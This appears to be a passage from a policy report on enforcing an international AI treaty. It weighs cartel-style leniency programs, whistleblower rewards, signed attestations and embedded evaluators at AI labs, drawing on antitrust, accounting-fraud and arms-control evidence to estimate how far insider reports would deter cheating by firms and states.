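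The calculation assumes that a company that decides to confess is always the first to do so. If both companies rush to confess and each has an even chance of being first, the 22% rises to 36%, because a company that confesses second is no better off than if it had kept quiet.

### What happened to real cartels

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied all American cartel charges over 20 years. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump when the leniency program starts. If it also discourages new ones, discoveries should later fall, because fewer cartels are left to find. Miller found both the jump and the later fall. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background paper for the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), notes that the jump remained after Miller accounted for the economy, the enforcers' budget and the fines they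 imposed. This partly answers the concern that larger fines caused the jump.

The later fall is harder to interpret. Miller had to infer the number of hidden cartels from the ones prosecutors found, and cartels that had become better at hiding would produce the same fall.

The European evidence is mixed. *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023) describes a study by Brenner of 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. Investigations were about a year and a half shorter after leniency began, but Brenner found no increase in the number of cartels detected. *25 Years of Leniency Programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2019) is more positive. In the 182 decisions by the EU and Spanish authorities that it examines, cartels formed after leniency began didn't last as long as those that had started and ended before it.

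Many companies confess to a cartel too late to stop it. Using 16 years of European decisions, Zhou and Gartner found in *Delays in Leniency Application* that companies often apply for leniency long after their cartel has collapsed. Jaspers (2019), in *Leniency in exchange for cartel confessions*, cites a study of 40 international cartels in which 53% had ended before anyone applied. A late confession still lets an authority collect fines and compensate victims, but in an AI case the forbidden model would already exist.

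Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because the researchers can see every one. Students usually act as companies in groups of two to four that can agree on prices, and the researchers randomly choose which groups can use leniency. Hinloopen and colleagues conclude from these experiments that leniency generally reduces the number of cartels, exposes more of them and lowers prices. It can work even when the authority has no chance of finding a cartel by itself. It also works better with a high fine and a low chance of detection than with a low fine and a high chance of detection, which matches the prediction in the table.

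Two results are less encouraging for a treaty. Leniency works less well when participants can talk freely, probably because they can reassure each other, and partners in an AI project would talk every day. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009) also found that leniency prevented some cartels but made the surviving ones more stable.

### Why confessions fell, and how cartels adapt

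Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. They then recovered, and OECD (2025) counts 383 applications worldwide in 2023, the most since 2016. More recent OECD figures, which leave out the United States, show a 20% drop in 2024. Fewer cartels could explain a fall, but Lapenta considers that explanation too optimistic.

Authorities may have caused part of the decline by relying on confessions and investigating less themselves. In the example above, cutting the chance of discovery from 10% to zero raises the level of distrust needed for a confession from 22% to 30%. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to keep looking for violations even if confessions were plentiful.

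Lawsuits are another likely cause, because immunity is worth much less if somebody else can still punish the confessor. A company that escapes the authority's fine may still have to compensate its customers, and its confession makes it easy to sue. Jaspers interviewed 34 people in the Netherlands, 11 cartel members and the rest lawyers, and found that the rise of these lawsuits made leniency unattractive.

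Cartels have also found ways to protect themselves. Hinloopen and colleagues cite evidence that companies bought more minority stakes in one another in countries that adopted effective leniency programs, perhaps to hold their cartels together. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows in theory that companies might form "sacrificial cartels" in minor products and confess to those to protect more valuable ones. Jaspers found that some Dutch companies used leniency strategically or made false confessions, though less often than the literature suggests.

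Excluding the worst offenders from amnesty can also backfire. In one experiment that Hinloopen and colleagues describe, denying amnesty to ringleaders led more participants to become ringleaders. A likely reason is that ringleaders who can't get amnesty have nothing to gain by confessing, so the other participants can trust them. In 2002, the EU stopped excluding instigators from full immunity. A treaty should probably offer amnesty even to the company that proposed the violation.

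### How generous leniency makes cheating cheaper

Spagnolo and Marvão warn in *Cartels and Leniency* that an authority can use leniency to win many convictions while deterring fewer cartels. In the two-company example, if a company could wait until its partner had confessed, then confess too and pay only half the fine, it would lose 20 instead of 70. It would then have no reason to confess first unless it thought its partner was more than 50% likely to confess.

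Discounts also reduce the expected fine for joining. With a 10% chance of discovery and a fine of 100, the expected fine is 10, so a project worth 8 to each partner isn't worth the risk. If both could halve their fines by confessing once inspectors arrived, the expected fine would drop to 5 and the project would become profitable.

In AI the bigger danger is that the confessor keeps what it gained. The American program makes companies compensate their victims where possible, but a lab that has trained a forbidden model may still have it. If the lab could confess and keep the full 30, it would do better by cheating and confessing than by staying silent. Amnesty should require the lab to give up the model and every copy. The lab's researchers would still know what they learned, so a treaty could also restrict the lab's next training run or refuse amnesty for a second offense.

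Full amnesty might also end when the training run does, with only a reduced penalty for confessing after that. This would give partners a reason to confess while inspectors could still stop the model from being finished. The reduction would have to be large enough that people still confessed after the run, because inspectors would need their help to find copies of the model.

### Which AI partners might turn on each other

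Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* suggests that the lessons of antitrust also apply to other crimes that need several participants, such as corruption and financial fraud. A few kinds of AI project fit that description.

Leniency is perhaps most likely to work on a lab and its cloud provider. The provider's records show which chips ran the forbidden job, and the lab has the model. The provider could rent the same chips to other customers, so it probably gains less from keeping the secret. If its gain were 12 instead of 30, it should confess as soon as it saw more than about a 2% chance that the lab would confess. But some providers have invested in the labs they sell computing power to, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic, and they would damage their own investment by exposing the lab.

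Chip smuggling usually involves several companies, such as a reseller, a freight company and a buyer. They may hardly know one another, which makes distrust easy to create. Amnesty also costs the authorities nothing up front, so it could work where there is no large fine to fund a whistleblower award. But a small reseller may be a shell company that its owners can abandon. The owners would fear prison more than a fine, so the offer should cover them personally.

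Two AI companies sharing a forbidden project would be most like a cartel. Each might gain from the other's punishment, since they compete for customers. Inspectors could also copy American prosecutors' "Amnesty Plus" policy, under which a company caught in one cartel gets amnesty for revealing a second, along with a lower fine for the first. In 2002, roughly 30 American grand juries were investigating international cartels, and more than half of those investigations had started from evidence found while investigating another industry. An AI company caught with an undeclared training run might similarly reveal where it bought its undeclared chips. Inspectors would have to watch for companies that confess to a small run to draw attention away from a large one.

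In all these partnerships, a company has to worry about its partner's staff as well as its partner's management. The US program is open to individuals who took part in a cartel, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy*. If 25 people at the partner company each had an independent 1% chance of confessing, the chance that at least one would confess would be about 22%, enough to make the other company consider confessing first.

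Two states could also cheat together, for instance if one hid the other's chips. The reward for confessing would have to be relief from sanctions. Libya is a rough precedent. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States. Two months later Libya announced it would give up its nuclear weapons program, and its disclosures helped expose its supplier, the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004, but no treaty had promised Libya this in advance. Allied states may also depend on each other for defense or trade, in which case betraying a partner would hurt a state far more than a fine.

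Whoever the partners are, the amnesty has to be certain. If an executive council voted on each case after the confession, the treaty would repeat the mistake of the 1978 American program, which left companies unsure of amnesty when they confessed. The parties could instead write the conditions into the treaty and let the inspectorate apply them. They should also agree that one confession counts in every member state, so that a company with amnesty in one country isn't prosecuted in another. The European Commission lets companies discuss a possible application without naming themselves or their industry, and an AI inspectorate could do the same.

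### When a government is behind the project

A government can remove the fear that leniency depends on. In the two-company example, a company whose government secretly repaid more than 70 of the fine of 100 would do better to stay silent, even if it knew its partner was about to confess. A government could also refuse to collect the fine.

A government can also punish the confessor. Telling foreign inspectors about a secret state project could bring espionage or treason charges, which cartel members rarely face. If those charges harmed the company and its executives as much as a loss of 50, the company should confess only if it thought its partner was more than 78% likely to confess. If the harm equaled a loss of 70 or more, it should never confess. Companies from two countries would each face this threat at home, so they might trust each other more than members of an ordinary cartel do.

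A government that runs the whole project itself has no partner who might confess first. In the example, a violator working alone would confess only if it thought inspectors had more than a 30% chance of catching it. Leniency might still persuade a new government to reveal what its predecessor had done, as Russia did with the Soviet germ weapons program in 1992.

The people inside the project are one another's partners in it. About 20 of them would know for certain that it broke the treaty. They would have the best evidence and be the most guilty, so ordinary whistleblower protection may not be enough for them. Amnesty would at least remove one of their reasons to stay silent, the risk of punishment.

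If these 20 people had the same gains and losses as the companies in the example, each should confess once the average chance that a colleague would confess passed about 1.3%. But their own government is unlikely to punish them for the violation while it still wants the project. So they would lose little by being second to confess, unless they expected to travel abroad or expected the government to fall.

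Staff on a covert project might also fear that a government caught cheating would blame them, as Iraq blamed Hussein Kamel for hiding weapons documents. An engineer who expected to be blamed would have a strong reason to confess first. The inspectorate could encourage this by telling staff at declared sites that amnesty is available but guaranteed only to the first to confess. But amnesty from an international body would give little protection without asylum to someone still living under the government they had exposed.

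## Would signed attestations and embedded compliance officers help?

Awards and leniency give people more reason to speak, but the inspectorate still has to wait for a volunteer. A treaty could instead make certain people responsible for knowing whether a declaration is true and reporting it. It could require attestations, which are signed personal statements that an activity complies, with penalties for signing falsely. It could also place resident officers inside labs or data centers who report to someone outside. Both measures should make cheating harder at declared sites, but they would do little about undeclared ones.

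### Who would sign, and for what

Scher suggests that labs capable of forbidden research regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each saying that no such research is under way or planned. Scher considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator.

The model for signed attestations is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a public company to personally certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, know of no false statement in it, and are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if they did so willfully.

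Many companies also have lower-level managers sign for their own part of the accounts first. In an AI company, the data center manager could sign for the number of chips and what they ran, the training lead for the size of each run and the model it started from, and the chief executive for the list of sites. Most people would then vouch only for what they can see, and inspectors would know whom to ask about a discrepancy.

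An early test of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's certification requirement came at HealthSouth, an American hospital chain that had overstated its profits for years. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, resisted certifying the accounts in August 2002 but gave in, then went to prosecutors the following March. HealthSouth's chief executive, Richard Scrushy, became the first to stand trial under the act. Five former finance chiefs testified against him, but he said they had hidden the fraud from him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005. The duty to sign probably helped push Smith to confess, but it wasn't enough to convict Scrushy. A treaty could make it harder for executives to plead ignorance by having them attest that they asked specific people specific questions.

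### Did certification change behavior?

After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies changed how they manipulated their accounts. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys found that manipulation through accounting estimates rose until 2002 and then fell significantly. But companies did more "real earnings management", such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target, which is harder to detect and usually legal. The act also tightened auditing, and the scandals made companies cautious, so the study can't isolate the effect of the signatures. An AI lab might similarly move work into areas the attestation doesn't cover.

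In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their recent accounts, and investors' reactions were mixed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that share prices hardly reacted. Hirtle (2006) looked only at banks and found that their shares rose when they certified. One explanation is that outsiders find banks especially hard to judge and so learn more from a signature. That would apply to AI labs too, which are at least as hard to judge.

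### Choosing the signers

A lab that chooses its own signers can choose people who know nothing. Suppose 300 people work on a forbidden run and 15 of them would refuse to sign a statement they knew was false. If the inspectorate picks five of the 300 at random each quarter and never picks anyone twice, 40 people have to sign over two years.

| Who understands that the run is forbidden | Who picks the signers | Chance of at least one refusal in two years |
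|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Inspectorate | 89% |
| 20, one of whom would refuse | Inspectorate | 13% |
| 20, one of whom would refuse | The lab, from the other 280 | 0% |

Inspectors can move a lab from the second row toward the first by showing each signer the part of the declaration that covers their own work. They should also ask about every missing signature, or the lab will replace anyone who refuses to sign.

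Attestations, like a law against concealing violations, could give people who have already broken the rules a reason to stay quiet. A treaty should let signers correct a statement without penalty for some months if they explain what was wrong.

### Inspectors and monitors who stay

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Operators must give them office space and immediate access to the plant, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Residents at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio still missed acid eating a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid, which workers found in 2002. The operator later admitted that its employees had knowingly given the commission false information. Being on site every day helps only if inspectors look in the right place and doubt what the staff tell them.

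Courts sometimes put a monitor inside a company that has broken the law. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers over e-book prices and appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to monitor the company. Apple had to pay him and fought both his fees and his requests to interview senior executives, but it couldn't dismiss him because the court had appointed him. Two years later the Justice Department recommended ending the arrangement because Apple's compliance program had improved, though it complained that Apple had never really cooperated.

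### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the fall of 2026, AI companies began giving outside evaluators much deeper access without being legally required to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, were getting "employee-like access". Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but says it can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners.

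A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's work will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it looks a lot like contract work. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
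|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of past runs |
| Company's power over reports | No veto; can require redactions in preset categories, and decides what falls into them | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Can request redactions of non-public information; bars results about internal-only models |

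METR took no payment for its first long assessment at Anthropic but received free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is also refusing payment, while OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce's complete report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will receive the unredacted findings.

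OpenAI's terms for outside assessors have improved. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes earlier contracts that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on December 4 that the limits on Apollo's access could leave it unable to determine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model acting against its users.

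### What METR found, and what it could publish

Inside access has already revealed details that a public document obscured. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When a lab declares a training run just below a treaty's limit, an embedded compliance officer could similarly compare the declaration with the lab's internal figures.

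METR did this work over eleven weeks with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training compute and headcount, which a treaty inspectorate would want to know. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk.

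By contrast, the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report. The terms let the company veto publication, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Reviewers with deeper access would see more that a company might want to withhold, so there will probably still be a tradeoff between good access and a full public report. A treaty might tolerate that if the inspectorate saw everything and published only whether the lab had kept within the limits. Rival governments would then have to trust the inspectorate's conclusion without seeing the evidence, which would be hard if the Prover chose the people who reached it.

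### What a treaty would have to change

**Appointment and pay.** The inspectorate should choose the residents and pay them from a common fund. The best evidence is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a field experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in Gujarat, India. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories then polluted less. The rechecks and a later bonus for accuracy may explain part of the improvement, so an inspectorate should adopt both.

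OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff. States would want a similar right for security reasons, but a treaty should cap the number of refusals. Otherwise, a state could reject every competent candidate.

The Chinese government won't accept an American's assurance about an American lab, so some embedded officers would have to be foreigners. The treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. Between 1988 and 2001, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They watched the gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they couldn't wander through the factory. Foreign officers at a data center could likewise count the chips that arrive and read the power meters without seeing any code. Watching the gates is less effective for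 AI, though, because a stolen algorithm or a finished model can be sent out over a network.

No government is likely to let a foreigner inspect its classified military AI projects. One compromise would pair the foreign compliance officer with a citizen of the host country who has a security clearance but works for the inspectorate. The foreigner would decide which questions to ask, and the colleague would go in and find the answers. This would work only if the host country's secrecy law lets the colleague report a violation. Even then, having family and a pension in that country could discourage the colleague from reporting.

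**A direct line.** Residents should be able to report what they learn to the inspectorate immediately. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but it would give a lab time to delete the evidence of a forbidden training run.

The rules on talking to staff need the biggest change. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the embedded assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would alert the company to a whistleblower before they could report anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo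 can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may only say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Under a treaty, any employee should be able to talk to the resident without the company's knowledge. If the resident routinely talked with the whole team, whistleblowers would have the same cover that the rotating visits to inspectors give them. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that such conversations "help you find your blind spots."

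### Capture and hidden buildings

People who spend years inside a company can come to see things its way. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to be a real check on it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

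Bank examiners, whom Anthropic itself uses as a comparison, have had the same trouble. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, after seven months on the job. Segarra said managers had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflicts of interest, and she had secretly recorded some of the meetings. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose account was right.

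Inspectors seem to be stricter when they are more distant from the firms they inspect. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. An international inspectorate could rotate its resident inspectors every two or three years and have inspectors from different countries check each other's work. It would lose some expertise each time someone left, which matters when so few people understand frontier training runs.

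Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it likes. A state could expel treaty residents too, but it couldn't do so quietly. When North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, other governments understood it as a warning, and within two weeks the country announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A treaty could make expulsion a violation in itself and let the other parties demand a challenge inspection the same day.

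Embedded compliance officers can do least about a forbidden project in a separate building, whose staff sign no attestations. But if the project recruits from declared labs, an officer who has lunch with a training team every week will notice when four of its best engineers leave in the same month and nobody can say where they went.

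## How much would the threat of insider reports deter firms and states?

The threat of insider reports would probably deter some firms from breaking an AI treaty. It would be much less likely to deter a state that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, though it could still slow that state's project. Beri and Baker expect an international whistleblower program to discourage cheating by making discovery more likely. How much it discourages cheating depends on what the violator hopes to gain and what it could lose.

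### When cheating pays

A violator that weighs only its expected gains and losses will cheat when:

**gain − cost of hiding > chance of detection × penalty**

Suppose a firm would gain $2 billion from a forbidden model and faces a $5 billion penalty. A 40% chance of detection is enough to deter it, because 40% of $5 billion is $2 billion. If the firm also has to spend $500 million hiding the project, a 30% chance is enough.

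This assumes that the firm keeps its gain even if inspectors catch it. If inspectors catch the firm early enough to take the model away, detection costs it $7 billion in all, and a 29% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The table applies both assumptions to other violators.

| Violator | Expected gain | Penalty | Chance needed if it keeps the gain | Chance needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
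| Firm | $2 billion | $5 billion | 40% | 29% |
| Firm that spends $500 million on hiding | $2 billion | $5 billion | 30% | 21% |
| Firm facing a smaller penalty | $2 billion | $1 billion | No chance is enough | 67% |
| State seeking a decisive advantage | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | No chance is enough | 91% |
| The same state, with a 10% chance of success | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 100% | 50% |

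Insiders alone might not make detection likely enough to deter the first firm. If 300 people know about the violation and each has a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of a report within two years is 45%. If inspectors can confirm 60% of true reports, the chance of detection through insiders is 27%. Adding other methods with an independent 20% chance of catching the firm would raise the total to about 42%, just enough to deter it.

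The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. A penalty of $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows per violation, wouldn't outweigh a $2 billion gain even if detection were certain. Investors may punish a firm more than regulators do. *Whistle-Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* reports that companies' shares fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market over five days when employees' allegations of financial misdeeds became public. A fall of that size would reduce the value of a $200 billion company by $5.6 billion. But investors can't react to a confidential report until the inspectorate announces what it found.

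A state is harder to deter because it may value a decisive lead in AI far above any penalty its rivals could impose. The $10 trillion in the table is only an illustration, and a government that feared for its survival might not put a price on the lead at all. If inspectors found the project after it had succeeded, the state might be powerful enough to ignore the penalty, so insiders would have to report the project early enough for others to stop it. Even then, deterrence would require a 91% chance of detection, far above the 27% in the example.

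The last row suggests a better way to deter states. If chip tracking and limits on research cut the project's chance of success to 10%, the expected gain falls by nine-tenths. A 50% chance of detection is then enough to deter a state that would lose its gain.

A government may also cheat because it suspects that its rival is cheating. A working channel for insiders could reduce this suspicion slightly. Suppose each government thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has a secret project, and insiders would expose such a project 27% of the time. If no confirmed report arrives, each government's estimate should fall to about 7.5%.

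### Does fear of insiders change behavior?

Some of the best evidence comes from tax evasion. Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, copied its customer files in 2002 and later sold information about German customers to German intelligence for about €4.2 million. The leak became public on February 14, 2008, when police detained the chief executive of Deutsche Post on tax charges. Many tax evaders had probably never considered the risk, because this was apparently the first such leak from a bank in a tax haven.

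*The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (Johannesen and Stolper, 2017) compared foreign households' and firms' deposits in tax havens with those in other international banking centers. The two moved together before the leak, but in the first quarter of 2008 haven deposits fell by more than 10% relative to the others. Deposits that banks held with one another showed no similar fall, so the financial crisis is a less likely explanation.

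Shares in 46 listed Swiss banks with known links to tax evasion also fell. Johannesen and Stolper found that they dropped 2.2% more than market movements would predict in the four days after the leak. Banks that American prosecutors later investigated lost 6.1%, while Swiss banks with no known links had no unusual losses. Investors evidently expected the business of hiding money to shrink, although some of the withdrawn deposits may have gone somewhere harder to trace.

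Twelve later disclosures, including the Panama Papers, had much smaller effects. Johannesen and Stolper suggest that evaders learned from the first leak to take the risk into account and learned little new from later ones. The first confirmed report under an AI treaty might likewise deter more than the next ten, so the inspectorate should publicize it as widely as it can without exposing the source.

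Rewards for whistleblowers seem to reduce accounting fraud modestly. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* points out that the number of tips can't measure this effect, because it doesn't show how many people decided against fraud. Berger and Lee instead compared two groups of companies when the SEC's reward program took effect in 2011. Some companies already faced a similar threat because pension funds in states with broad false claims laws owned their shares. Among companies facing it for the first time, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12–22% relative to the first group.

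Nobody can observe undetected fraud, so Berger and Lee estimated its probability from patterns in the companies' accounts. An earlier analysis by Lee put the reduction at about 7%, according to Chicago Booth. Even the higher estimates leave most fraud in place. If about 11% of large companies commit fraud, as a study cited by Berger and Lee estimates, a 17% reduction would still leave more than 9% committing it.

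A company may also behave better after one of its employees blows the whistle. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* found that companies facing whistleblower allegations misreported their finances less than comparison companies for at least two years after the year of the allegation. The sample covered 317 public companies whose employees had complained to the government about retaliation between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. These companies already knew that someone had talked, so the result is weaker evidence about companies that have never had a whistleblower.

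The largest estimate comes from *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023), a study of four groups of whistleblower lawsuits over fraud against Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people. For most groups, Leder-Luis compared spending on the disputed type of care with a weighted mix of unchallenged types whose spending had grown similarly, sometimes in different years. The lawsuits led to $1.9 billion in settlements and saved Medicare an estimated $18.9 billion over five years.

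In one of the four, whistleblowers accused hospitals of manipulating their costs to collect extra payments for unusually expensive patients. These payments were about $500 million a month when the main lawsuit began, then fell by more than half. Medicare also changed the payment formula in 2003, which probably explains part of the fall. That part would still be a benefit of whistleblowing if the lawsuit helped officials see the formula's flaw. Under a treaty, one report about a way of fooling power meters could similarly let inspectors fix the meters everywhere.

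Leder-Luis chose the largest cases the data allowed, so the average lawsuit probably saves much less. The study also measures what happened after particular lawsuits, not how much fraud there would be if whistleblowers had no right to sue.

The threat of insider reports may deter even violations that leave few records, which would matter for a ban on AI research. Raleigh (2023), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, compared companies by how much the SEC's program had changed the likelihood of whistleblowing. Monash University's *How whistleblowing incentives stop insider trading* describes the results as evidence that rewards can deter insider trading, which often leaves little paper trail.

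None of these violators was a state. Fear of exposure led Iraq to hand over weapons documents after the insider Hussein Kamel fled, but it had not stopped Iraq from expanding its biological weapons work 11 years earlier. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its germ weapons program after signing the treaty that banned it, but that treaty had no inspectorate for an insider to approach. There is therefore no good historical test of whether a working channel would deter a state.

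### How much secrecy slows a violator

A violator that isn't deterred may try to reduce the number of witnesses. In *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor*, Lin, Song and Wang (2025) found that foreign firms covered by the SEC's program cut their US-based accounting staff relative to other foreign firms. The covered firms didn't cut other American staff, sales or investment, so they were apparently trying to avoid whistleblowers. Accounting work is fairly easy to move abroad, but a covert AI project would have more trouble replacing experienced researchers.

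Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, set out five levels of protection against theft of the ideas behind AI models. The two strictest involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to change how a lab works and to conflict with productivity. The conflict is sharper for ideas than for finished models, because a lab can lock a model in a secure server but has to control conversations to protect an idea.

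They don't estimate how many months of delay this would cause, and nobody appears to have measured it for AI. The Manhattan Project offers some indirect evidence. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, wanted strict compartmentalization, but Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, held regular meetings where scientists from different divisions discussed their problems. Edward Condon, a senior physicist and the laboratory's associate director, resigned after about six weeks in 1943, largely over the security rules. This suggests that some of the project's leaders thought secrecy would slow it. The openness also helped Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy, learn about work outside his own.

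Tadepalli's formula for software progress gives a rough estimate of the possible delay. A project that keeps its computing power but cuts its researchers from 300 to 75 progresses at about 47% of its former speed, so two years of work takes about 4.3 years. If the isolated researchers are also 30% less productive, it takes about 5.2 years.

The smaller team is still less likely to leak, even though its work takes longer. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one report falls from 45% with 300 people over two years to about 28% with 75 people over 4.3 years. The violator lowers its risk of exposure but finishes more than two years later. That delay could be a serious drawback if the treaty expires soon or inspectors are getting better at finding hidden chips, but a patient state might accept it, because its rivals would be holding back in the meantime.

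A covert project will probably lose less by working in an isolated building as AI agents replace researchers. It will also lose less if labs adopt strict secrecy anyway to protect themselves from spies. The project would then lose little, and its building would no longer look suspicious.

### The dispute between the RAND and Oxford groups

Baker and colleagues, in their RAND working paper, think a full whistleblower program could provide meaningful evidence of compliance by itself and would also help protect the technical layers by exposing people who tamper with chips or sensors. Harack and colleagues, in the Oxford report, think such a program could help in open settings such as academic research but assume it won't work for militaries or secret government projects.

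The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Baker and colleagues call the reliability of the human layers "unclear" and accept that a state might find enough loyal people to keep a secret. Miles Brundage is an author of both papers, though the Oxford report notes that its authors don't agree with every claim in it. The groups also consider different cases. Baker and colleagues look at projects that use thousands of chips for months, while Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that a treaty might have to cover very sensitive military uses of AI.

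Baker and colleagues disagree most with Harack and colleagues about whether a state can run a major project using only people it trusts. Baker and colleagues emphasize that leading models have involved hundreds of people, as well as builders and suppliers. Harack and colleagues think the state can keep the violation away from anyone who might report it. The Soviet germ weapons program supports Harack and colleagues' view, since very few of its insiders spoke to outsiders. But the Soviet Union could build its program almost entirely with its own institutions, whereas most states would need foreign chips and would have to involve suppliers they didn't choose.

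Researchers also disagree about whether inspectors can identify the relevant staff. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could check the company's staff list, partly with employees' help. Harack and colleagues reply, in effect, that inspectors can confirm the people they are shown but can't prove that there are no other relevant staff. They consider it much easier to account for advanced chips than for everyone who might know a fact. Harack and colleagues are probably right about a separate secret building, but probably too pessimistic about a declared lab, where coworkers would notice if a team were missing from the list.

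Threats are even harder to check, because inspectors couldn't verify that a state had made none. Private visits to inspectors let people speak without being overheard, but a state can warn an engineer beforehand that their parents will be harmed if anyone reports the project. Asylum doesn't protect relatives who can't leave. Harack and colleagues point out that a state could also threaten to punish the whole group, or persuade staff that its spies would learn who had spoken.

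Even an unreliable whistleblower program could be useful alongside other checks. Harack and colleagues explain that if two methods are independent, a violator's chance of evading both is the product of its chances of evading each. Suppose a violator has an 80% chance of evading the whistleblower program. If technical checks miss 60% of violations, adding the program cuts the violator's chance of escaping detection from 60% to 48%. If they miss only 5%, it cuts that chance from 5% to 4%. Insiders would therefore add most in a treaty's early years, if that is when technical checks are weakest.

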